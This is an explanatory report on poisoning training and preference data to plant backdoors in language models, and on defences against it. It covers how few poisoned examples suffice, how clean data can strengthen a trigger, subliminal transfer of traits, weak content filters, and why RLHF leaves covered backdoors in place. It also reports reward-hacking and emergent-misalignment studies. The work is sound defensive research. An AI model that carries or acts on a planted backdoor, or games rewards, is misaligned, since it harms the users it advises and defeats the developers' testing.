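Their most worrying case involves reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of whether a task has succeeded. Some developers who have to train on examples of reward hacking add an instruction that openly asks for it, hoping the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave normally without it. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on reward-hacking examples with such an instruction, then asked it general questions under the same instruction. It gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, not far above the 4.3% rate before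 fine-tuning.

They then kept the dataset at 970 examples but replaced four fifths of the poisoned ones with clean answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. This left about 194 poisoned examples, yet they had a larger effect than 970 had on their own, and the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a company testing its assistant in the usual way would have noticed nothing.

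The effect was larger in other settings. In one, researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for users with a particular first name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on none without it. This relies on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, provided that both started as the same model.

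The effect also appeared without subliminal learning, when the poison was a list of obsolete bird names, which can push a model into talking as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B did this in 8% of its answers to users with the trigger name. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised that to 72%. An AI judge scored the answers, and the researchers found it lenient, but the gap is too wide for leniency to explain.

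#### Why this happens

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the bad behaviour. Training tends to fit the examples with the smaller change to the model. The task is a prominent feature, covering the kind of request and the whole format of the answer, while the trigger may be a single name, so a small change that links the bad behaviour to the task is enough to fit the examples. The model then behaves normally in an ordinary conversation, where the task is absent, even if the trigger is present.

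Clean examples show the same task without the bad behaviour. To fit both these and the poisoned examples, the model has to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger rather than the task.

They express this as a ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line with a penalty on large coefficients. The share of the trait that a model shows in conversations containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q·m))

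Again, b is the number of poisoned examples, and m is the number of clean ones. The clean task's similarity to the poisoned one is q, which runs from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how strongly the penalty discourages tying the trait to the task, and c measures how strongly it discourages tying the trait to the trigger. a is much smaller than c.

The researchers use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term is 1,500/50, or 30, and L is about 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples lowers that term to about 1.4 and raises L to 37%, while adding 100,000 raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0, so the last term stays at 30 and L at 3% however many are added. The term c/b limits how high L can go, and only more poisoned examples can raise that limit, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of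 them. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean examples, that minimum was about 500.

The experiments mostly support the account. When the researchers removed the names from the German data, leaving no trigger, the effect vanished. In the reward-hacking case, general instruction data had much less effect than matching data, producing rates between 6.0% and 9.7%. Training on the German poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, so the extra steps were not the cause. But the equation does not explain why some models learn the trait from poison alone if there is enough of it, as another small model did with about 50,000 examples. It also leaves out the training algorithm, which had a large effect.

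The language experiments used two small models, of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and datasets that the researchers built themselves. Nearly all the experiments trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Nobody has shown the effect in a large model or with poisoned examples found in real-world data. The rise from 7% to 16% comes from three runs per setting, each scored at its worst point. It's best to treat these results as showing that the effect exists, not that it is common.

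It does fit the finding that clean data made little difference to the Llama backdoor. Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with one showing a refusal of a harmful question that lacked the trigger. Their training data therefore always included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, which may be why more clean data changed so little.

A company that tests its data in batches can miss a backdoor. Suppose the accounting company suspects one contractor, fine-tunes a trial model on that contractor's conversations alone and finds nothing wrong. The same conversations could still produce a backdoor when mixed with similar ones from everyone else. A trial on the full mixture would be more informative, but it would reveal the backdoor only if the tests included the trigger.

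### Poisoned preference data

The data discussed above is text that a model learns to imitate, whereas a dishonest RLHF annotator can only influence which of two answers counts as better. SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, tested what such an annotator could achieve. The group used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and about 42,500 real comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In a fraction of these comparisons, the researchers added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred.

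Poisoning the reward model took few examples. Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73% of test comparisons. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced that to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Accuracy did not fall on prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary check of the reward model would not have revealed the poisoning.

But poisoning the reward model did not always backdoor the language model trained against it. The researchers trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. After one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. At 3%, it took two passes and the backdoor was weaker. An attack confined to one harmful topic also worked at 3%.

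#### What the separate reward model does

The difference between RLHF and DPO helps to explain this. Both start from the same measure of error on a comparison. If x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, training tries to make this small:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here r is a score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other.

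In RLHF, the reward r comes from the reward model, and a poisoned comparison changes only that model's weights. The language model changes later, when it is trained on its own answers. For the backdoor to reach the language model, it has to generate a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger, and the reward model has to score that answer clearly above the safe alternatives. If the language model rarely generates such answers, training has few of them to reinforce.

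A weakly poisoned reward model does little to reinforce the backdoor. With 42.5% accuracy on triggered comparisons, it scores the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of them, not much more often than chance. At 5% poison, it does so in about 72%, and there are more triggered prompts to train on. SPY Lab gives both as reasons why more poison helps the attack, and also suggests that RLHF may tolerate bad labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

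DPO computes the score from the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant that controls how far π may move from π₀. To lower the error on a poisoned comparison, training has to make the harmful answer more likely relative to the safe one directly in the language model, even if the model would never have written that answer by itself. In this respect DPO is closer to SFT, where the attacker also supplies the text that the model learns from.

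#### How large the difference is

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, used the same comparisons to attack DPO in three 7-billion-parameter models. Their main result was that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, compared with the roughly 4% they give for PPO. The comparison is not quite fair, so these figures don't establish that DPO is eight times as vulnerable.

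The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker chooses the most influential comparisons to poison. With randomly chosen comparisons, DPO also needed about 4%. GPT-4 rated how harmful Llama 2's triggered answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the answers scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. With 0.5% random poison, they scored 2.26, about the same as with 0.1%.

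To select the comparisons, the attacker must first train a clean model on the same data. An ordinary annotator could not do that, although an insider might. Selections made for one model also transferred poorly to others, and those made for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those made for the other two models. Selection therefore helps a well-informed attacker but may give a careless or opportunistic one almost no advantage.

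SPY Lab tried a similar selection against PPO, poisoning the comparisons with the widest gap between the safe and harmful answers, but it did not help. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of learning protect PPO, which agrees with the reasoning above, but they did not test this directly. Their DPO runs also made two to five passes through the data, while most of the PPO runs made one, and extra passes helped the attacker with both methods.

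There are reasons not to rely too heavily on RLHF's apparent robustness. SPY Lab assumed that PPO would reuse the prompts from the comparisons. Fresh prompts would probably make the attack harder, since the trigger might never appear. But the comparisons came from an existing dataset, and an annotator who could see the target model's own answers might choose more effective examples to poison. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark that Souly and colleagues cite, also found attacks on preference data feasible, including against DPO. The models in both studies described here are several generations old.

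It is also unclear whether an attacker needs to poison 4% to 5% of the data or a fixed number of examples. SPY Lab thought the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw, because two passes at 3% worked less well than one at 5%. But SPY Lab and Pathmanathan and colleagues each kept their dataset the same size throughout, so neither could separate the two effects the way the SFT experiments did. For a company with 10,000 comparisons, the attacker would need to poison 500 at a 5% rate, but about 2,100, more than a fifth of the data, if the number matters instead.

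## Checking the data and the base model before training

Poisoned data is easiest to deal with before training, when a company can simply delete it. The usual precautions, in order, are to record where every example came from, limit how much any one contributor supplies, remove duplicates, screen the content, read a sample by hand and keep versions of everything. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers much of this. It contains little information about how well each step works, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

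### Sources and contributors

A useful record includes who supplied each example, when, through which account or file and, if a model wrote it, which model. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed, append-only ledger, which people can add to but cannot quietly alter, and having anyone who revises an example sign the revision. This exposes tampering inside the company. It also lets investigators trace an attack on a finished model back to the training examples responsible, which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls poison forensics. But the record doesn't show whether an example is good, and if someone steals a contractor's password, the thief's examples will be recorded under the contractor's name.

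Some public datasets need an extra check because they are only lists of web addresses from which users download the content. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and change what the company receives. NSA estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in one. To guard against this, the dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash (a tamper-resistant checksum) for every item, so that the company can discard anything that has changed. Hashes don't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed them. For example, Wikipedia releases copies of its pages at known times, and NSA cites an analysis finding that attackers who edited just before each release could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

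The NSA's guidance doesn't recommend limiting how many examples each contributor can supply. Its closest advice is that developers using web-crawled data should trust an item only if it appears on many different sites. But the experiments on poison counts give good reason to set a limit, and to set it as a number of examples rather than a percentage. On Souly and colleagues' fitted curve, a limit of 10 examples in a dataset of 10,000 would hold a single contributor's attack success rate to about 5%.

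A limit of 10 would require at least 1,000 contributors. The accounting company could manage that with user logs, but not with contractors who each write 500 conversations, so it would have to review the contractors' work more closely. An attacker can also get round a limit by opening several accounts, so a limit is more useful where opening an account takes some effort.

### Duplicates

Hashing finds exact copies, and fuzzy matching or clustering finds near copies. NSA recommends removing both mainly because repetition distorts what a model learns, but removing them also stops an attacker who writes one poisoned conversation and submits it 100 times. Exact matching is not enough, because an attacker can vary the copies. NIST describes an incident at VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family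 and caused the service to misclassify that family.

Near-duplicate matching misses poisoned examples that share a purpose but are worded differently. It can also delete good data if the company sets it too aggressively, because hundreds of customers ask how to reset a password in nearly the same words.

### Screening the content

A filter can search for harmful content, unusual words or examples unlike the rest. Suppose that 100 of the accounting company's 10,000 conversations are poisoned, rather than 40. The fitted curve shows roughly what different filters would achieve:

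| Poison caught | Poisoned examples left | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50 | 96% |
| 70% | 30 | 70% |
| 80% | 20 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 5% |

A filter that catches half the poisoned examples is almost useless here, and most of the benefit comes as the catch rate rises from 70% to 90%. Any attack with a threshold will behave similarly, though the exact figures will differ. Two filters that each caught 70% would leave only nine poisoned examples if their mistakes were independent, but in practice they may well miss the same subtle ones.

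The main drawback of filtering is the time spent reviewing false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 clean conversations (99) and catches 90 poisoned ones, the company has 189 conversations to read, more than half of them harmless. At three minutes each, that takes about nine and a half hours. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it would take 54 hours.

The company could delete everything flagged and lose only about 1% of its good data. However, the false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across types of conversation. Refusals and conversations about security settings look unusual beside routine questions about invoices, and they may be the examples the company most needs to keep.

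NIST cites work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, "When this phrase appears, advise switching off two-step login" has the same form as "when the customer mentions a refund, explain the refund policy". A filter therefore has to rely on a guess about what poisoned data looks like. NIST adds that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is small and stealthy.

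The NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues published results five months later that weaken the case for this advice, and Clarke and colleagues have since shown that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

### Filters under realistic conditions

*Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, tested whether simple filters could stop an attacker inside the organisation. The attacker, either an employee or a misaligned model, wanted Google's Gemma 3 12B to become fond of turkeys or of the United Kingdom. The training also had a legitimate purpose, to shorten the model's answers. The defenders knew that purpose but not the attacker's.

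In the SFT attack, a model that had been told to love the target wrote short answers to 10,000 ordinary prompts, and the researchers removed every explicit reference to the target. In the reinforcement learning attack, the training set had 500 prompts, some chosen to bring up the target, and the scoring secretly rewarded praise for it. The researchers wrote those prompts or picked them from an existing dataset.

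The researchers tried three filters. The first used an AI judge to look for suspicious themes across the dataset and then check each example against them. The second flagged words that were much more common than in a clean reference dataset, and the third flagged examples whose meaning was closer to the rest of the suspect data than to the clean data. For comparison, they also deleted 10% of the examples at random. Each cell gives the percentage of poison caught, followed by the percentage of clean examples wrongly flagged. The SFT datasets were entirely poisoned, so they have no second figure.

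| Filter | SFT, turkeys | SFT, UK | RL, turkeys | RL, UK, written prompts | RL, UK, existing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 10 | 10 | 7 / 11 | 7 / 11 | 8 / 12 |
| AI judge | 4 | 10 | 19 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 23 / 16 |
| Word frequency | 2 | 6 | 32 / 1 | 11 / 1 | 6 / 3 |
| Meaning | 16 | 7 | 68 / 1 | 6 / 0 | 11 / 0 |

Thirteen of the 15 catch rates for the real filters are below 25%, and eight are no better than random deletion, although the filters usually removed much less clean data. Even the best result, 68%, would leave 32 of the accounting company's 100 poisoned conversations, enough for about 75% attack success on the fitted curve. That result came from prompts about turkeys, which stood out because they appear in only 0.1% of the ordinary dataset, compared with 2.2% for the United Kingdom. Bad advice about logins in a dataset full of login questions would probably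 be closer to the United Kingdom case, which was harder to filter.

Filtering made no visible difference to the SFT attacks. The reinforcement learning attacks became weaker after filtering, but for the UK they weakened about as much after random deletion of data, so Draganov and colleagues could not rule out chance.

False alarms may also be more common on other data than the table shows. When the researchers ran their filters on a clean set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach refusals, the word filter flagged 78% of it, although it was set to flag about 10%. A company using such a filter could throw out most of its safety data.

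These attacks needed far more poison than the backdoors in earlier experiments. The SFT attack needed about three quarters of the dataset, which an outsider could rarely supply. Scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning also fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which a careful company might notice. The study is therefore better evidence that simple filters are weak than that this attack is likely. The guardrails in *Malice in Agentland* did little better against a quite different attack.

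### Harm inside a good example

Filters usually judge an example as a whole, so harmful content can get through inside a mostly useful example. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that two guardrail models blocked far fewer harmful question-and-answer pairs when these shared a training example with ordinary maths problems. Screening each question-and-answer pair separately might catch some of those the models missed, though they did not test this.

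Their defence works during training instead, by reducing how much the model learns from suspicious tokens. It uses two reference models: an untouched copy of the safety-trained base model, and another copy that the researchers fine-tuned on 2,500 harmful answers. If p is the probability that the safe copy gives to the next token in the training example, and q is the probability that the unsafe copy gives it, the method multiplies that token's influence on training by approximately

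w = min(1, 2p / (p + q))

When the two copies agree, as they normally do on a maths problem, w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If the safe copy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe copy gives it 0.49, w is 0.04 and the model learns almost nothing from that token.

An and colleagues tested this on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, with harmful material hidden among maths problems or summaries of conversations. In the best case, Llama 2 trained on maths, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 42% after ordinary SFT to 1.3%. In the worst case, Gemma 3 trained on summaries, it fell only from 90% to 75%. Only two of the nine combinations of model and data reached the 1–3% range that the paper highlights. When just 1% of the examples contained harmful material, the rate for Qwen2.5 fell from 32% to 16%. Performance on the intended task usually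 dropped by a few points at most.

The method also preserved more of the model's refusals when the training data was entirely ordinary. Llama 2 answered 22% of harmful requests after standard SFT on the summaries alone, and 2% after training on them with the defence.

A company could add this method to its filters, but it detects only the kinds of harm the unsafe copy has learned. Advice to switch off two-step login contains nothing toxic, so both copies might assign it equal probability. The method also needs a clean base model, because a backdoored one would make a poor safe reference.

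### Reading a sample by hand

People reading the data can notice problems that a filter was not set up to find. If the company reads 300 of its 10,000 conversations at random, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 100 poisoned examples. With 40 poisoned examples, the chance is 70%. If a good filter has already reduced them to 10, the chance is only 26%, so finding none in the sample is weak evidence that no poison remains. The company should also read some examples from every contributor, because a random sample may include none from a small one.

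A reviewer can read a poisoned example without recognising it. Someone checking spelling and tone may pass a polite answer containing bad security advice, so at least one reviewer should know the subject. Triggers are even harder to spot, because an odd phrase in one conversation looks like chance, and the pattern appears only when several such conversations are compared.

### Subliminal learning

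Hand review also fails when the data contains no visible sign of a problem, as may happen in subliminal learning, which is behind some of Clarke and colleagues' results. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains the standard set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue short sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student from the same base model on the numbers, without the instruction about owls. Afterwards, the student names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

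According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), code and written reasoning can pass on a trait, as numbers can, and the trait can be misaligned behaviour rather than a harmless preference.

The usual explanation is that training a teacher model to love owls slightly changes its weights, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. When a student with the same original weights learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction to the teacher's, and it acquires the preference too. If the student started with unrelated weights, training on the same numbers would move them in a different direction.

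Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, at least in small models. Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues had suggested that it did, because they found no transfer between models that had started separately. Tang and colleagues used variants of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, and trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of less than one point.

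The accounting company would be at greater risk if its old chatbot and new assistant came from the same base model, because the training data includes the old chatbot's logs. It could leave out the chatbot's answers or choose a different base model, but only if its records show which model wrote what. The risk shouldn't be overstated, since Draganov and colleagues' SFT attack needed a large share of the dataset, partly because it relied on subliminal learning, and Tang and colleagues studied only simple preferences such as animals and colours.

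Innocent-looking data can also do harm in ways other than subliminal learning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies in which harmless or unrelated data made models misaligned. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

### Keeping versions

Some poison will get past every check, so the company needs to be able to undo a training run. To do that, it needs to save the exact dataset, the settings, the order of the examples and the starting weights. The NSA recommends storing each change to the data as a new entry, verifying the database's signature before every run, and not training if the check fails. If the company later suspects a contractor, it can repeat the run without that contractor's work and compare the two models.

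The NSA also says that companies should not store suspicious data. Keeping a copy where the training system cannot reach it is probably better, because investigators will need it to work out who supplied the poison and what else that person submitted. Keeping earlier versions of the dataset helps only after someone has detected an attack by other means.

### Choosing and storing a base model

Reviewers cannot read a base model's weights the way they can read a set of conversations. Some tools scan the weights for signs of a trigger, but most checks before training concern where the model came from.

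The company should first confirm who published the base model. Following a link from the developer's own website reduces the risk of downloading from a lookalike account or taking an altered copy under a familiar name. The company should then compare the file's hash with one from a separate source, because an intruder who can replace the model on a page can also replace a hash listed there.

Some model file formats can carry programs as well as weights. In the 2023 edition of its taxonomy, NIST listed weaknesses in deserialization, the process of turning a stored file back into objects in memory, among the threats to AI supply chains. Python's pickle format, long a common way to store models, can run instructions as a file loads. The safetensors format is safer because it stores the numbers without executable code. The company should also refuse to run custom code that comes with a model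 unless someone has read it. These precautions stop ordinary malware but not a backdoor the model has learned.

NSA says that developers should disclose their data sources and certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised, and it advises caution with any model that lacks these assurances. Such a certificate doesn't cover compromised data that the developer failed to detect, and a company that downloads a free model may have no contract that entitles it to one. Published training data is more useful because, although nobody can read all of it, the company can search it for a suspicious phrase that turns up later. Fully open models such as Olmo 3 allow this, while many open-weight models come with little more than a general description of their data. A company that wants searchable training data may have to accept a less capable model.

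Whichever model it chooses, the company should keep an untouched, read-only copy, including the configuration files. It can use the copy to measure what fine-tuning changed, start again after a bad run, check whether someone has edited the stored weights, or provide the safe reference in An and colleagues' defence. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the copy cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, so it also makes sense to follow NIST's advice and treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. If the accounting assistant cannot change login settings, a backdoor that survives all these checks can still cause it to give a customer bad advice, but not to switch off two-step login by itself.

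## How RLHF changes a model, and why it can miss a backdoor

Screening will miss some poisoned data, so a company may apply RLHF to a model that already has a backdoor. RLHF improves the model's answers to a set of training prompts, and those prompts probably won't contain a rare trigger. Without the trigger, RLHF never scores the planted behaviour, which can then change only as a side effect of other learning. RLHF can make the behaviour much rarer if the prompts do contain the trigger and the reward model scores the behaviour low enough.

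### The RLHF objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express the aim of RLHF as finding the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the model in training gives to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E stands for the average over those prompts and answers. π₀ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was when RLHF began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from that copy:

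KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

The KL divergence is zero if the trained model and the starting model give every answer the same probability. An answer whose probability has risen from 20% to 80% adds log 4, or about 1.4, each time the trained model gives it. The constant β sets how strongly training penalises divergence, so a large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. Without it, training can settle on a narrow set of answers that score highly only because of those mistakes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

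Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this objective to train InstructGPT, an influential early OpenAI assistant. RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so they added a term that rewards it for predicting pretraining text well. This term could reinforce a backdoor if that text contained the poison.

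### The prompts and answers that count

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the objective as an average over N training prompts, so how the model answers any prompt outside that set affects neither the reward nor the penalty.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in ten million. The chance that 100,000 randomly chosen prompts contain it at least once is

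1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, which would have a 0.3% chance of including the trigger. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks in theirs, which would have a 0.002% chance, and their ten passes over the same tasks would not raise it. A company would need about 30 million different prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger.

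These figures depend heavily on the trigger. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 would turn up about ten times in 100,000 prompts, and one that is a whole subject, like those Dubiński and colleagues produced by accident, could be even more common. But an attacker will usually prefer a rare trigger, to avoid notice.

RLHF also scores only the answers the model gives, so if the prompts don't contain the trigger, it can penalise the planted behaviour only when the backdoor misfires. If the accounting assistant has a false-trigger rate of 0.2%, answering 100,000 ordinary prompts once each would produce about 200 pieces of bad login advice, and a good reward model would give them low scores. The assistant could learn never to give the advice, or only to avoid giving it when the trigger phrase is absent. Both rules fit the data, but learning the narrower one would make the backdoor more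 precise.

Training on one prompt affects the answers to others, because the same weights produce them all. Tomihari works out how a small training step changes the model's answer to any prompt, even one outside the training set. The change is approximately a sum over the training answers, each weighted by its reward, after the penalty, and by a measure of how similarly the model processes the training prompt and the other prompt. Part of that measure is the similarity of the model's internal representations, which was fairly high even between different examples. It averaged 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Training on ordinary prompts therefore probably has at least some effect on the answer to a prompt containing a trigger.

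Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove a related result for a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They studied mathematical reasoning, but a strategy in the theorem can be any behaviour, including a planted one. If training multiplies the odds of a strategy by some factor on one prompt, it multiplies them on an unseen prompt by that factor raised to the power c, where c measures how much the two prompts' features overlap.

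For example, a backdoored model might follow its planted rule 99% of the time when the trigger is present, which is odds of 99 to 1. Suppose training on an ordinary prompt divides the odds of that behaviour on that prompt by 100. If c is 0.5, the odds on the triggered prompt fall only by a factor of 10, to 9.9 to 1, and the behaviour still appears 91% of the time. If c is 0, the odds on the triggered prompt don't change. The effects of training prompts multiply, so many small overlaps can have a large combined effect. However, the theorem assumes that training leaves the features fixed, and training a real model usually changes them.

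### When the training prompts include the trigger

The RLHF objective has a known best solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so answers with higher rewards become more likely relative to answers with lower rewards. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, to make the probabilities add up to 1.

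Take a triggered prompt with only two possible answers, a harmful one that starts at 99% and a safe one that starts at 1%, and let β be 1. If the reward model scores the safe answer 5 points higher, that answer's share becomes 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, against 0.99 for the harmful one. After rescaling, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.99/2.47, or 40%. A gap of 10 points would leave it just under 0.5%. The result depends a great deal on how strong the backdoor was to begin with:

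| Harmful answer at the start | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 5 | Reward gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 97% | 40% | 0.45% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.5% | 31% |

The size of the gap depends on how bad the answer looks to raters. In the preference model that RLHF normally uses, raters would choose the safe answer 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 99.3% of the time with a gap of 5, which is plausible for openly dangerous instructions. Advice to switch off two-step login is polite and solves the customer's immediate problem, so a quarter of raters might well prefer it. After RLHF, the model would then still give that advice 97% of the time when it saw the trigger, even if the training prompts had included the trigger. A poisoned reward model, like those SPY Lab trained, can score the harmful answer higher, so that RLHF strengthens the backdoor.

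The formula never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero, however large the gap, because it multiplies one positive number by another. So even at its theoretical best, RLHF with a penalty suppresses a covered backdoor rather than removing it.

#### The anchor to a poisoned model

If the model was poisoned before RLHF began, the reference model π₀ contains the backdoor, and the penalty discourages its removal. On the triggered prompt above, reducing harmful answers from 99% to 1% incurs a penalty of 4.5β, which the gain in reward has to outweigh. On ordinary prompts, a poisoned reference model behaves much like a clean one, so the problem isn't visible there.

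Some developers replace the reference model with the current one partway through training, which lets the model move further from the original. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), doing this repeatedly has the same effect in theory as dividing β by the number of rounds. In the example, two rounds with a reward gap of 5 would have the same effect as one round with a gap of 10.

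A β of 1 also makes the anchor look stronger than it usually is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used values of 0.01 and 0.02 in RLHF, with rewards rescaled to a standard range, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) set the penalty to zero. Developers calculate rewards and penalties in different ways, so these settings are not strictly comparable with one another or with the example. But at β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 has the same effect in the formula as a gap of 10 at β = 1. The best solution would then almost never produce a covered behaviour that the reward model scored even slightly lower than the alternative.

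Training may stop well short of that solution. It can reinforce a safe answer only when the model gives one, and a strongly backdoored model seldom does. Many developers now use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the group's average (*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, 2026). If a model gives harmful answers 99% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight will be harmful in 92% of cases. The reward model may still score some of them higher than others, but there is no safe answer to reinforce. If the trigger appeared in only one prompt out of 100,000, the model would have very few chances to learn a different response.

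### How clean training can erode a backdoor it never triggers

SFT can weaken a backdoor even when the training examples don't cover it. When Zhan and colleagues trained backdoored programming agents on clean examples, attack success fell sharply. They explain this with a formula for how a single step of clean training affects the backdoor.

The formula uses the backdoor loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the planted response to a triggered input. A low loss means a strong backdoor. After one step,

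new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η · (G_b · G_c)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. G_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, a list with one number for each weight that shows how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. The dot between them means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

If the product is positive, a step that lowers the clean loss also lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor loss, to a first approximation. If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. For example, in a model with two weights, a backdoor gradient of (2, −1) and a clean gradient of (−1, 1) give a product of −3. With a step size of 0.01, one step would raise the backdoor loss from 0.10 to 0.13 and lower the probability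 of the planted response from about 90% to 88%.

Zhan and colleagues measured the product divided by the length of the backdoor gradient, using clean programming sessions. For ordinary backdoors in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, they got −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135. Because of the division, these figures cannot be used directly in the formula, but their sign is unchanged. All three are negative, which means clean training initially worked against the backdoor in each model.

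The likely reason is that clean sessions teach an agent to issue normal commands in situations that closely resemble the triggered ones. Tomihari's analysis of reinforcement learning is consistent with this. When a model's internal representations are all fairly similar, one effect of rewarding an answer is to make its words more likely in every context. Rewarding ordinary answers would therefore make the planted one slightly less likely even when the trigger is present. Clean data on an unrelated subject might have much less effect.

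#### Why one step cannot predict a whole run

Zhan and colleagues' SFT took 3,000 steps. If the product were −20 and the step size 0.00001, each step would raise the backdoor loss by 0.0002. Over 3,000 steps, the loss would rise by 0.6, enough to lower the probability of the planted response from near certainty to about 55%. This estimate assumes that both gradients stay constant during training, but they change.

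The gradient from clean data tends to shrink as the model learns that data. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the average training loss fell from about 0.22 over the first 100 steps to below 0.03 over the last 100. A model that already fits its clean examples has little left to learn from them, so training may stop weakening the backdoor while part of it remains. Attack success also fluctuated during these runs instead of falling steadily.

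The gradients can also change direction. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how models lose refusals after harmless fine-tuning in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They prove that, under certain conditions, updates that at first have no effect on safety behaviour will bend towards the weights that control it. Early in the run, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training can multiply it by 16. Their theorem is about safety behaviour rather than backdoors, but it shows why a product of zero at the start of training is weak evidence about its value at the end.

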